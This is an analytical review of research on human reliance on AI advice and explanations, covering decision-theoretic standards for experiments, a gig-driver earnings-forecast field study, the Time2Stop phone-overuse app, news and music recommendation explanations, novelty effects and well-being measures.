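Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker is unfair if the people lacked the information to make the ideal choice. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) checked for this problem in 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Its standard applied to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of those did so only for some groups.

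Participants need to know what they can choose, what might happen, how the researchers will score each result, and enough about the probabilities to weigh the options. Researchers should then score each decision by what the person knew when making it. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake even if the day turns out dry.

One of their invented examples shows how an experiment can fail this test. Participants decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. They learn that it predicts correctly for 80 per cent of flights and they see its confidence in each prediction, but nobody tells them how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure means. The experimenters find that people follow wrong advice more often when they see explanations, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

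The missing delay rate matters a great deal because it affects how often the AI's warnings are right. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80 per cent of late flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones, so its overall accuracy is 80 per cent whatever the delay rate. If 10 of 100 flights are late, it correctly warns of 8 delays and gives 18 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its warnings are right. If 50 are late, it correctly warns of 40 delays and gives 10 false alarms, so four in five warnings are right. Without the delay rate, participants cannot tell whether ignoring a warning is sensible or foolish.

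Researchers also make their results harder to interpret when they pay participants by one rule and judge them by another. Only seven of the 39 studies used the same rule for both. Some paid participants a flat fee, which gave them no indication of how bad each type of error was.

An experiment that falls short of this standard can still show that an explanation raised or lowered accuracy, RAIR or RSR, if researchers assign people to groups at random. Hullman and colleagues object only when researchers also conclude that people decided badly. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are newer than this sample, so the proportion of well-specified experiments may have changed.

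### Decisions without a settled answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that better formulas will not help with many of the decisions that matter. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes the path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measure, the hiker relied on the AI appropriately, since the advice was correct. But that measure leaves out the options of waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or phoning someone more experienced.

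Benk and Sokol say that trust calibration, and the reliance measures used to test it, require three things. There must be a known right answer. The standard for judging the AI must stay the same, but it may change if the AI's advice changes what the user wants. And the problem's goals, options and possible consequences must be fixed and known in advance. They call such problems "small-world" and contrast them with "large-world" problems, in which people may not know what could happen. Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the theory of rational choice that Guo, Wu and colleagues use, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large worlds.

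Benk and Sokol accept that the framework of Guo, Wu and colleagues works well once the decision problem is settled. They complain that researchers routinely turn large-world problems into small-world ones to study them. They also think Hullman and colleagues tie the field to a narrow idea of decision-making by treating studies outside their framework as mainly descriptive.

Hullman and colleagues had already answered some of this. They do not expect people to be perfectly rational, and they welcome research that explores what people value without grading their choices. But a researcher who says people decided badly has to say what a good decision would have been. Anyone who rejects the standard theory should defend an alternative with equal rigour. If an experiment is left vague, participants will guess at different goals and the researchers will not know which ones, so the vagueness does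 not make it more realistic. Researchers could instead ask practitioners what matters to them and build the answers into the scoring of a later experiment.

Formal models can also include some of the hiker's other options. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a person who can gather more information, at a cost, after receiving the AI's advice, as a loan officer might. For the hiker, waiting for the fog to clear could count as gathering information. The advice affects what the person knows and what else she decides to find out, so it may help or harm her final decision. But the model still requires a list of possible situations and a value for each result, which Benk and Sokol doubt that people always have.

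The hiking example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. The AI answered a question about distance when the hiker also cared about safety, but a researcher could fix this by adding shelter and injuries to the scoring. An AI that changes what people want is a harder case because no fixed score would work. Both sides seem to agree that reliance measures suit settled problems, and mainly disagree about how much of real life these problems make up. The table applies their conditions to a few decisions.

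| Decision | Does the right answer become known? | Are the options and goals settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Yes, whatever the forecast was | Yes |
| Deciding whether a mole is cancerous | Usually only after a biopsy | Largely |
| Deciding whether to grant a loan | Only if the bank grants it | Largely, from the bank's point of view |
| Choosing an airport for a diverted flight | Often not, since several may be acceptable | Partly |
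| Deciding whether to end a friendship | There may be no right answer | No |

Forecasts meet the conditions best. Loan decisions and mole diagnoses only partly meet them, because the answers are not missing at random. RAIR and RSR calculated from old loan files may therefore not hold for applicants the bank rejected. Personal and moral questions, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines, may have no single correct answer. Raees and Papangelis see a related difficulty with generative AI, because a long answer can be partly right and a user may accept only some of it.

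If researchers don't have the right answers, they can check whether people follow the AI more when it states high confidence. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, warn that this is a poor substitute for checking against the right answers, since an AI can be confident and wrong. In several studies that used this measure, people's reliance came to match the AI's confidence more closely, but their decisions did not improve.

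Reliance can also be judged by how people reach a decision. Benk and Sokol favour this, although they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a practical version, in which airline pilots chose where to land after a diversion. In one scenario, both the AI and the company's preferences favoured Hanover. The researchers counted choosing Hanover without considering the traffic there as over-reliance. One pilot in eight did this without AI, compared with six, four and three in eight with three designs of the AI system.

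The groups were very small. This method also depends on the researchers' judgement, because they had to decide beforehand that a competent pilot would consider traffic. They had consulted pilots in a focus group, but were still surprised when nearly everyone in another scenario chose Casablanca, including the pilots who had no AI to recommend it.

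## Gig drivers' trust in an earnings forecast over time

Gig drivers carry passengers or deliver food for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash, and choose their own hours. They decide when to work without knowing what an hour will pay, because the platforms keep changing their rates and disclose little about how they set them. A driver who works on Friday evening instead of Saturday morning never learns what she would have earned on Saturday.

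Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that forecast their earnings and recommended hours. They wanted to know how the drivers' trust would change over a week of real work, and whether showing the forecasts' uncertainty would affect it. Few studies follow trust this way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) points out that trust changes with experience, yet most research on trust in language models uses predefined tasks or controlled settings.

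### How the tool chose hours

The forecast used records from August 2023 of roughly 100,000 to 300,000 jobs in each of four US cities, supplied by Gridwise, an assistant app for gig drivers. For every hour of the week, the tool averaged what drivers on the participant's platforms had earned in that city. These averages stayed the same throughout the study.

Each driver entered the hours when they were available and either a limit on working time or an earnings target. For drivers with a limit, the tool chose the hours that would

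maximise Σ eᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is the forecast for hour j on day i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the tool recommends that hour and 0 if it does not. For drivers with a target, it minimised the number of hours needed to reach the target. Suppose a driver is free for five hours with forecasts of $12, $18, $15, $17 and $14. If she wants to work for three hours, the tool picks the ones worth $18, $17 and $15. If she wants to earn $30, two hours are enough.

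Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the drivers to four displays.

| Display | Earnings figures |
|---|---|
| Single estimates | An average for the week and for each hour |
| Daily estimates | An average for each day and for each hour |
| Ranges | Pessimistic, average and optimistic figures for the week and for each hour |
| Ranges with hedged wording | The same ranges, with a more cautious introductory sentence |

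The ranges count as an explanation because they help a driver judge how much to rely on a forecast. An average of $16 could describe an hour that nearly always pays about $16, or one that pays $6 as often as $26. A range does not explain why an hour pays well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also treats information about uncertainty as a type of explanation. In its experiment, these explanations did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

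The daily estimates gave drivers extra figures without showing any uncertainty. They served as a comparison that could show whether drivers simply liked having more numbers.

### Seven days of surveys

The drivers used the tool for seven days within a two-week period. Each driver received the day's schedule by email half an hour before their available time began, and was free to ignore it. Drivers could earn up to $40 in gift cards for completing the surveys, including a $20 bonus for finishing the study.

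Chen and colleagues measured trust before the first day of driving, at the end of each day, and at the end of the study. Drivers rated their agreement with statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and their trust score was the average of these ratings. On the first six days, they also said whether they intended to rely on the tool more, less or about as much the next day.

The three surveys used different statements, which limits comparisons between them. The three daily statements were that the schedule was easy to follow, that it gave all the information the driver needed, and that the driver had followed it when unsure. The first is about ease of use and the last is about behaviour. A schedule will probably seem easier to follow on the seventh day than on the first, even if the driver does not trust it more.

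### What ranges did to trust

Before anyone had driven with the tool, trust averaged 4.18 among drivers who saw ranges and 3.34 among those who saw single estimates, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Ranges could have been expected to lower trust, since they make it obvious that a forecast could be wrong. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, plots showing the distribution of possible outcomes had reduced both trust and reliance.

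| Display | Started | Finished | Trust before use | Trust on day 1 | Trust on day 7 | Trust looking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimates | 13 | 6 | 3.34 | 3.56 | 3.89 | 4.00 |
| Daily estimates | 14 | 10 | 3.63 | 3.03 | 3.73 | 3.72 |
| Ranges | 12 | 7 | 4.18 | 3.81 | 4.38 | 3.86 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 12 | 11 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 3.62 |

(The scores for days 1 and 7 include only drivers who finished.)

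This first result is the study's best evidence that ranges raise trust, because it was measured before any of the 51 drivers dropped out. But it measures a first impression, which a laboratory experiment could also have captured.

The evidence from the following week is weaker. Trust rose by about 0.10 points a day faster with ranges than with single estimates, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.070). Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ranges led drivers to maintain their trust. Trust rose slightly faster still with daily estimates, and that difference was significant (p = 0.035), but they dismiss it as too small to matter in practice. It is hard to accept the first trend and reject the second, and the daily estimates showed no uncertainty.

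When drivers looked back over the whole week, the four groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the average was highest for single estimates. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a broad question may miss daily changes. But the daily questions have a problem too, because one was whether the schedule provided all the information the driver needed, and the ranges provided more of it.

Chen and colleagues think the ranges worked because they suited the task. Drivers plan in dollars, so they can use a dollar range directly, whereas they would have to interpret a plot of probabilities. *When Should I Trust This?*, a 2026 study of chatbots, cites compatible evidence that numerical confidence can improve trust calibration, but that people can find precise figures hard to interpret and act on. Chen and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their study did not test it because the drivers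 never saw a plot.

### The hedged wording

Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges with hedged wording trusted it 0.82 points less than drivers who saw the ranges alone (p = 0.037). On the sixth day, the hedged group was also significantly less willing to rely on the tool. No two groups differed significantly on any other day. Comparing every pair of the four groups on each of six days makes 36 comparisons, so one significant difference could easily arise by chance.

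Chen and colleagues conclude that hedging cancelled the benefit of the ranges, but the hedged and ordinary forecasts differed in more than caution. The ordinary forecast read "it is estimated that you will earn" a given amount. The hedged one read "On average, based on historical data, a driver following this schedule will earn" that amount. It drops "estimated", itself a hedge, and replaces "you" with "a driver", so the drivers may have objected to a forecast about somebody else. Chen and colleagues suspect something similar, since thinking about other drivers does not help people predict their own earnings.

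One driver in the hedged group, who wanted to make $30 an hour, could not make sense of the low end of the range. "Obviously no one's ever gonna work if it's just $4 or $5 an hour," he said. The figures came from drivers with different habits, but the wording had not made this clear to him.

Lower trust is not necessarily a failure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *I'm Not Sure, But* that people have called for language models to express uncertainty so that users will rely less on convincing but wrong answers. If the earnings forecasts were poor, the hedged wording may have brought trust closer to the level their accuracy justified.

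### Who stayed and who relied on the tool

Seventeen of the 51 drivers did not complete all seven days. The hedged group had some of the lowest trust scores but lost only one of its 12 drivers, while the range group lost five of 12. The groups are too small to show that hedging keeps people in a study, and the completion bonus gave everyone a reason to stay. Still, continued participation is a poor measure of trust.

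Dropout also affects the main result over time. Among the 34 drivers who finished, average trust rose from 3.35 on the first day to 3.84 on the last. Both averages cover the same people, so the rise cannot be due to dissatisfied drivers leaving. But the drivers who left may have lost trust, and Chen and colleagues could not reach them to ask. Only seven drivers in the range group finished, so a one-point change in one driver's score would move that group's average by 0.14.

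Chen and colleagues scored drivers' reliance as 1 if they intended to rely on the tool more the next day, 0 if about the same, and −1 if less or if they did not complete the next day's activities. The score therefore records changes in intention, so a driver who followed every recommendation all week and planned to continue would score 0, as would a driver who planned to keep ignoring the tool. The daily survey also asked how many hours drivers had followed the schedule, which is closer to reliance in the usual sense, but the reliance score did not include their answers.

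Trust accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in this score. Chen and colleagues report that reliance fell by 0.22 points a day, but in their model that figure applies to a driver whose trust is zero, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. For a driver with the average trust score of about 3.6, the model predicts almost no change. More trusting drivers became slightly more inclined to rely on the tool over the week, and less trusting drivers became less inclined to.

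### What drivers did with the forecasts

Seven drivers gave interviews after completing the study. None of them had seen the single estimates. The four who had seen ranges liked them, and two of the other three would have preferred them. The third worried that a driver who was shown $12 to $18 and made $14 would feel let down, even though the forecast was right.

This could happen because some drivers treated the forecasts as goals. One said she had never set daily earnings goals before the study. Another always made more than the average figure, so he began to think of it as his minimum. Four of the seven used the tool mainly to see how well they could do within their existing routines, and one of them said she would have kept her routine anyway. A driver can find a forecast motivating without believing it is accurate or letting it determine when she works. The daily survey asked drivers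 how satisfied they were with their earnings, which is close to a question about well-being, but the models of trust and reliance do not include the answers.

### Whether the trust was calibrated

Unlike the volunteers in the skin-lesion study, drivers in the field setting could lose money from a bad schedule, and they learned each day what they had earned. Both differences should make it easier for people to match their trust to a system's performance.

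This seems to have happened on the first day. Drivers who thought their earnings had been about the same as the forecast trusted the tool more, by about 0.29 points in the statistical model. In the interviews, three drivers said their results from the first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the schedule later.

But this advantage shrank by 0.12 points a day, and Chen and colleagues infer that trust came to depend less on perceived accuracy. They do not discuss a strange implication of their model, in which trust rose by 0.13 points a day when drivers reported that their earnings had not matched the forecast and by only 0.01 when they reported a match. By the end of the week, the model predicts more trust after a mismatch than after a match. This reversal may not be real, because a linear model can be inaccurate at the ends of its range, but almost all the growth in trust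 came from the reports of mismatches.

That may not be badly calibrated trust, because a "mismatch" included days when drivers earned more than the forecast and days when they were not sure. One driver said she would have followed the schedule more consistently if she had been making more than it predicted. Drivers also reported from memory, and most of those interviewed could not recall whether their earnings had differed much from the forecast until the interviewer prompted them.

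*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust may be sensible, because an imperfect forecast can still be better than a guess, and people may need several days to find that out.

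Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that trust rose, but not that it became better calibrated. The forecasts were fixed averages that did not improve during the week, so drivers' trust may have risen towards the level the tool's performance justified or beyond it. Calculating a calibration gap requires a measure of that performance, but Chen and colleagues report only whether drivers thought the forecasts were accurate.

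With complete earnings records, researchers could check how often a driver's actual pay fell within the forecast range for the hours she worked. They still could not check whether the tool had recommended the best hours, because nobody knows what she would have earned in the hours she didn't work. Her pay also depends on which jobs she accepts, so a wrong forecast is not always the tool's fault.

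Benk and Sokol write that calibration is usually tested by varying how trustworthy a system is and observing whether people's reliance changes with it. Chen and colleagues varied the display but kept the forecasts the same. This matters because a display of uncertainty can make people more willing to accept a system's output without making them better at judging it. Highlighting uncertain words had this effect in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

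Researchers could compare hours whose forecasts already differ in dependability. This would be less harmful than giving some drivers deliberately bad forecasts, which would cost them income. A forecast of $15 to $17 for an hour is more dependable than one of $6 to $26, though both average $16. If drivers who see the ranges follow the schedule more often when the range is narrow, and drivers who see only the averages do not, then the ranges are helping drivers decide when to rely on the tool. Some drivers might reasonably choose the riskier hour for the chance to earn $26, so the researchers would also have to ask what each driver was aiming for.

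## Sustained engagement with a phone-overuse app and a news service

A third of the gig drivers did not finish a week with their forecasting tool. Longer studies usually aim to keep people engaged, but "engagement" can mean using a product, paying attention to an explanation, or making an effort to think about it. Someone may open a news app every day without ever looking at why it recommended an article, or glance at the reason each time without thinking about it.

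| Kind of engagement | Common measures | What the measures can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Using the product | Visits, minutes, articles opened, people still taking part after some weeks | Whether people are glad they spent the time |
| Attention to the explanation | Opening it, seconds spent on it | Whether people understood it |
| Effort spent thinking about it | Thinking aloud, questions about its content | How much effort people make when nobody is testing them |

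### An app that interrupts other apps

In *Time2Stop*, Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied explanations in an app meant to reduce people's use of other apps. Participants chose the apps they wanted to use less, mostly entertainment, social media and shopping apps. Whenever they opened one of these, and every five minutes while they used it, a model used data such as their location, the time and their recent phone use to predict whether they were overusing the phone. If it predicted overuse, a window covered the screen, and they could either leave the app or type 12 random digits to continue. The window also asked whether they agreed that they shouldn't be using the app at that moment.

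The system used SHAP to calculate which kinds of data had mattered most to the prediction, such as "location" or "app usage", and showed up to three of them as a row of icons. Tapping a button brought up slightly more detail, such as "time at frequent locations". This explanation is thin, because a student could learn from it that her location mattered, but not that she tends to lose an hour to videos whenever she is at home.

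The field experiment lasted eight weeks. For the first two, participants reported when they were overusing their phones, which gave the researchers data to train the model. After a week's break, the researchers recorded a week of normal phone use as a baseline, and then the prompts ran for four weeks. The analysis covers 71 people aged 18 to 27, recruited through university forums, who had scored high on a smartphone addiction questionnaire.

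### Four versions in rotation

During the four weeks of prompts, every participant used four versions of the system.

| Version | When prompts appeared | Learned from daily feedback | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance, at a rate based on the person's own reports of overuse | No | No |
| Fixed model | When the model predicted overuse | No | No |
| Adaptive | When the model predicted overuse | Yes, every night | No |
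| Adaptive with explanations | When the same model predicted overuse | Yes, every night | Yes |

Each participant switched versions daily, repeating the cycle of all four every four days. The researchers varied the order between people. Over 28 days, a participant would spend about seven days with each version. The researchers compared people with themselves because phone habits differ so much. If each person had used only one version, a few very heavy users in one group could have distorted the result.

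Orzikulova and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the versions daily makes lasting effects hard to see. If Thursday's explanations make someone realise how much she scrolls in bed, she may also scroll less on Friday, when the prompts give no reasons. Part of the explanations' benefit would then count towards the version without them.

### More agreement but no less phone use

The two adaptive versions used an identical model, so the difference between them comes from the explanations.

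| Measure | Effect of adding explanations | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that users judged correct | 53.8% higher | p < 0.05 |
| Share of prompts after which users stopped using the app | 11.4% higher | p = 0.07 |
| Daily visits to the chosen apps | 91.7% of baseline, compared with 89.8% without explanations | Not significant |
| Daily time in the chosen apps | 91.7% of baseline, compared with 89.9% without explanations | Not significant |

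The first two figures are relative, so an increase of 53.8 per cent could mean that people agreed with 62 prompts in 100 instead of 40. The researchers also divided each person's score by their score on random-prompt days before averaging, so a few people can have a large influence on the average. Someone who agreed with 5 per cent of the random prompts and 20 per cent of the explained ones would count as having improved fourfold.

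At baseline, participants visited the chosen apps about 95 times a day and spent 214 minutes in them. The gap between the adaptive versions therefore amounts to about two visits and four minutes a day, in favour of the version that gave no reasons. Random prompts alone brought visits down to 93.0 per cent of baseline, so most of the reduction did not depend on clever timing or on explanations. (The paper's summary gives the reductions for the adaptive versions as 7.0 and 8.9 per cent, although its detailed results imply 8.3 and 10.2.)

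Orzikulova and colleagues suggest that the explanations pushed some people into leaving an app without making them reflect, so these people soon came back. The way visits are counted may also explain part of the result for visits, since a person who leaves when prompted and returns ten minutes later has made two visits instead of one. Time spent does not have this problem, but it varied too much for the study to detect a difference of a few minutes. The safest conclusion is that the explanations had no detectable effect on how much people used their phones.

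### Better judgement or persuasion

The researchers call the first measure "accuracy", but it records users' own judgments, since there is no objective test of whether a person should be on Instagram at 11 p.m. The explanations changed how people judged the timing, but they cannot have improved the timing directly, because the same model chose the moments for both adaptive versions.

That could be a benefit. One participant said that seeing the reasons prompted self-reflection, "which often made me stop using my phone". A reason may help people admit something they already partly know. But it may just make an interruption look more authoritative, as the empty explanations in the Social Security experiment might have done.

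The exit questionnaire gives some support to the less flattering interpretation. After the experiment, the researchers told participants which version they had used on which days and asked them to rate each one. Participants rated the explained version slightly higher for effectiveness and trust, but their ratings of its timing did not differ significantly from those of the unexplained adaptive version (p = 0.15). The large advantage it had in the moment had mostly disappeared in these later ratings. However, participants may have remembered the versions poorly, and a single rating is less precise than weeks of answers.

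Explanations could also raise measured accuracy merely by making people more likely to answer the question. Answering was optional, and people answered 39,188 of 47,939 prompts. Accuracy was the number of prompts that people marked as correct divided by all the prompts, so unanswered prompts lowered it.

If the explanations did persuade people, they would also affect later prompts, because the model learned every night from the users' verdicts. Suppose a student agrees that she is overusing her phone, but only because the prompt gives a reason. The model then learns to treat similar moments as overuse and interrupts her at those moments on later days, with or without a reason.

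Researchers could test this by attaching the same kind of reasons to randomly timed prompts. If agreement rose just as much, the reasons would be persuading people whether or not the timing was good. Researchers could also ask people in the evening to judge that day's phone use without seeing the reasons again. Time2Stop let participants label their phone use later in the day, but they rarely did.

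### Who left the study

Of the 127 people who attended the introductory session, 49 dropped out. Twenty gave personal reasons, 17 had software or hardware problems, eight had compatibility problems, three were worried about privacy and one about the battery. The researchers excluded seven more because their data did not cover all four versions.

Over half of those who left did so for technical reasons, so their leaving is weak evidence of whether they liked the prompts. "Personal reasons" could include being tired of typing 12 digits to look at a message. Dropout is unlikely to have favoured one version, because everyone who stayed used all of them. It could have favoured one display in the earnings-forecast study, where each driver saw only one. The results of both studies apply only to people willing to put up with the tool for the whole period.

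Keeping an app like Time2Stop is not clearly a good sign, because someone who has got her phone use under control has good reason to delete it. A company that judged the app by how many people still had it after a year would count her deletion as a failure.

### News readers who did not see the reasons

Blendle was a Dutch start-up that gave its users a personal selection of news articles every day. In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017) first asked 541 users whether they would like to know why Blendle had chosen an article for them. Of the 120 who replied, 65 said yes and 24 said somewhat. Users who cared about the question may have been more likely to reply.

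The researchers then ran a 24-day experiment on all of Blendle's users. One randomly chosen group could see a reason, such as "Because you often read about" a given topic, by moving the cursor over a small "i" icon on the article's card. The other group got no reasons. The group with reasons opened 0.33 per cent more articles per user per day, not counting those for which the reader asked for a refund, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

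This result leaves open whether reasons affect readers, because only 9.8 per cent of the users in that group ever looked at one. Even if a reason had made everyone who saw one read 10 per cent more, the group's average would have risen by only about 1 per cent. Of the users who opened an article, about 1 per cent had seen the reason for it in the previous two minutes. The most viewed reason, that the editors considered the article one of the day's best, also did not depend on the reader's preferences.

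The experiment is better evidence about attention. Most survey respondents wanted reasons, but few users moved a cursor to see them. Ter Hoeve and colleagues suggest that a more prominent design might give a different result.

### Explanations in plain view

People may not read an explanation even when it is openly displayed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test did not follow it.

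The 87 per cent figure overstates how careless people were. The instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, and everyone who received it had already chosen the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. Some may have noticed the instruction and ignored it because it told them to get the answer wrong. Spillner and colleagues also consider it too well hidden. Participants did make an effort, since their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the final one. They seem to have saved effort where it would not have helped, since they spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

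However, time is a poor measure of thought. People who received a written explanation took about four times as long over the final choice as people who received none, and a designer who measured engagement by time would have ranked this format highest. But a paragraph takes longer to read. The written explanation also changed many minds, whether or not the AI was right. Among participants with no experience of AI, 76.7 per cent switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and it was right, and 73.3 per cent switched when they had been right and it was wrong. Despite the extra time, they were barely better at telling good advice from bad.

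Time2Stop's icons have the opposite weakness. People can understand them at a glance, but the icons give them little to think about. One participant was "not sure" whether the explanations were accurate because they were "very broad". Another was already well aware of their overuse and did not need the explanations.

### Reports of much larger gains

Blendle's result looks odd beside the figures technology companies and their researchers usually quote. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Piscopo, Inel and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk in which Xiting Wang of Microsoft Research Asia said that explanations can increase clicks on recommendations by up to 40 per cent. Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024) reports that Spotify's users were four times more likely to engage with a creator's work when they learned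 why Spotify had recommended it. The first figure is a best case, and the second could mean a rise from one person in a thousand to four.

*Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at YouTube Music in which a language model chose artists whom users had not listened to before and wrote a reason for each choice. Engagement with the parts of the app meant for discovering music rose by 22.43 per cent. The researchers conclude that the written reasons lower a "trust barrier" that keeps people from trying unfamiliar artists. But the experiment changed the artists and the reasons at the same time, so the whole gain could come from better recommendations. Engagement is also not a measure of trust, and extra listening in one part of an app may replace listening in another.

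*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix. It is a much cleaner test because some members saw explanations and others did not. A typical explanation compares a recommended film with one the member has already watched. The explanations shifted viewing towards titles members had not watched before, and more browsing sessions led to watching something. But these gains may be small, because an experiment with tens of millions of members can detect even tiny effects.

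Clicks also do not measure whether a reason is true. For Blendle, the researchers used simple rules to write plausible justifications that did not describe how the ranking worked. Netflix checks its explanations for accuracy and drops those that repeatedly fail, but a false explanation could still increase viewing by making a dull film sound appealing.

Researchers who study recommendations have long distinguished persuasive explanations, which convince people to take an item, from effective ones, which help them choose well. Piscopo and colleagues summarise a voice-shopping study in which explanations helped people make good decisions but didn't make them more likely to buy, so the explanations would have failed if judged by clicks or sales.

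### How novelty wears off

A new feature often gets attention because it is new. In a short test, this novelty effect can be hard to tell from a lasting benefit.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, studied a digital nudge for 28 days. They used AI to put participants' faces on videos of fitter people exercising, and asked the participants to watch a video before doing wall-sits and crunches every day. A comparison group exercised without the videos. Like Time2Stop's prompts, the videos are personalised messages that people see repeatedly, but they are not explanations.

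Enjoyment in the video group rose sharply, peaked between the fifth and seventh days, and then fell towards the level of the comparison group. A one-week study would have ended near the peak. The video group's performance improved faster than the comparison group's at first, and although its rate of improvement slowed from about the second week, it kept its lead. By the final week, it had improved since the first day by about 31 percentage points more than the comparison group for wall-sits and 28 more for crunches. He and colleagues think that participants had by then adopted the person in the video as their own standard. If so, a tool may still be working after interest in it fades.

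The number of active participants fell from 31 to 15, which makes the later results less reliable. The researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, but with groups this small they could have missed a large one. In the comparison group, people who finished had been more interested in the exercises at the start than those who dropped out. The researchers argue that this makes their result conservative, because they were comparing the videos against an unusually keen group. Such losses are common. The researchers cite a ten-month study of an activity tracker in which only 38 per cent of people were still using it after the first week.

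The effect of explanations in Time2Stop did not visibly fade over time. From the third four-day block onwards, the tendency to stop using an app after a prompt rose by 63.6 per cent in the version with explanations and by 19.1 per cent in the adaptive version without them. Orzikulova and colleagues left out the earlier blocks because a national holiday had disrupted them, and they report no significance test for the difference between the two trends. Because the versions rotated, people saw explanations on only one day in four, which may also have helped to sustain the effect. Explaining every prompt every day would be a harder test of whether it lasts.

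Predictability may be part of the problem. Compliance with the fixed model's prompts fell slightly over time, while compliance with random ones rose slightly. One participant had learned when to expect the fixed model's prompts, but found the random ones "refreshing" because they were hard to predict.

### More use as a bad outcome

Time2Stop succeeds when people spend less time in an app and YouTube Music succeeds when they spend more, but time spent doesn't measure whether people are better off. Orzikulova and colleagues mention research linking heavy phone use to anxiety and poor sleep, but they measured phone use and opinions of the prompts, and didn't use the well-being scales that other studies use. Even a large fall in phone use would not have shown whether participants slept better.

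Heavy use is not necessarily harmful, either. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use of conversational AI as a pattern that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. By this definition, a programmer may consult a chatbot all day without a problem, but someone who uses one for an hour every night may have a problem if she is losing sleep and hiding her use from her family.

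They surveyed 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI. People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones such as learning, reported more problematic use at the follow-up. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional purposes, meaning managing feelings or overcoming difficulties (0.69), than with frequency of use (0.44).

The higher correlation may come partly from the wording of the questions. The problematic-use scale draws on an earlier one that covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage feelings. The researchers measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Serious problems were rare, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale. Dropout probably removed some of the people most at risk, since those who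 did not return for the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition.

The study shows why visit counts alone are not enough to judge explanations, although it did not test explanations itself. If personalised explanations made people return to a chatbot twice as often, the count would not show whether they were getting more work done or finding it harder to stop. Suh and colleagues recommend asking people what they want from a system and watching for changes in what they use it for.

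Blendle's users could ask for a refund if an article disappointed them, and the experiment accounted for this regret by not counting refunded articles as read. Reasons that led people to open poor articles would therefore have done little to improve Blendle's results on this measure. Free services have no refunds, but they could ask a sample of users the next day whether they were glad they had followed a recommendation.

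## Well-being in stress planning, lifestyle advice and delivery work

News readers' answers about whether they are glad they followed a recommendation cover only a few minutes of their lives. Three studies look more promising as tests of well-being because they concern stress, lifestyle and how a platform manages its workers. None shows whether explanations improve well-being, although two collected data that come close to showing this.

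*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to evaluate explanations "for health and well-being", where well-being is the field in which the systems operate. The human outcomes it lists are trust, curiosity, reliability and users' mental models (their ideas of how the system works), but not well-being itself. The paper also adopts a European checklist that includes "societal and environmental well-being", which covers matters such as sustainability, employment and democracy.

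### What well-being questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure well-being by asking people about it. The common instruments cover very different periods.

| Instrument | What people report | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary ratings | How stressed or happy they feel, often several times a day | That moment |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | How often they have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | Past two weeks |
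| Perceived Stress Scale | How often they have felt stressed or unable to control important things | Past month |
| Mental Health Continuum-Short Form | How often they have felt happy, had warm relationships or belonged to a community | Past month |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | How far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" | Life as a whole |

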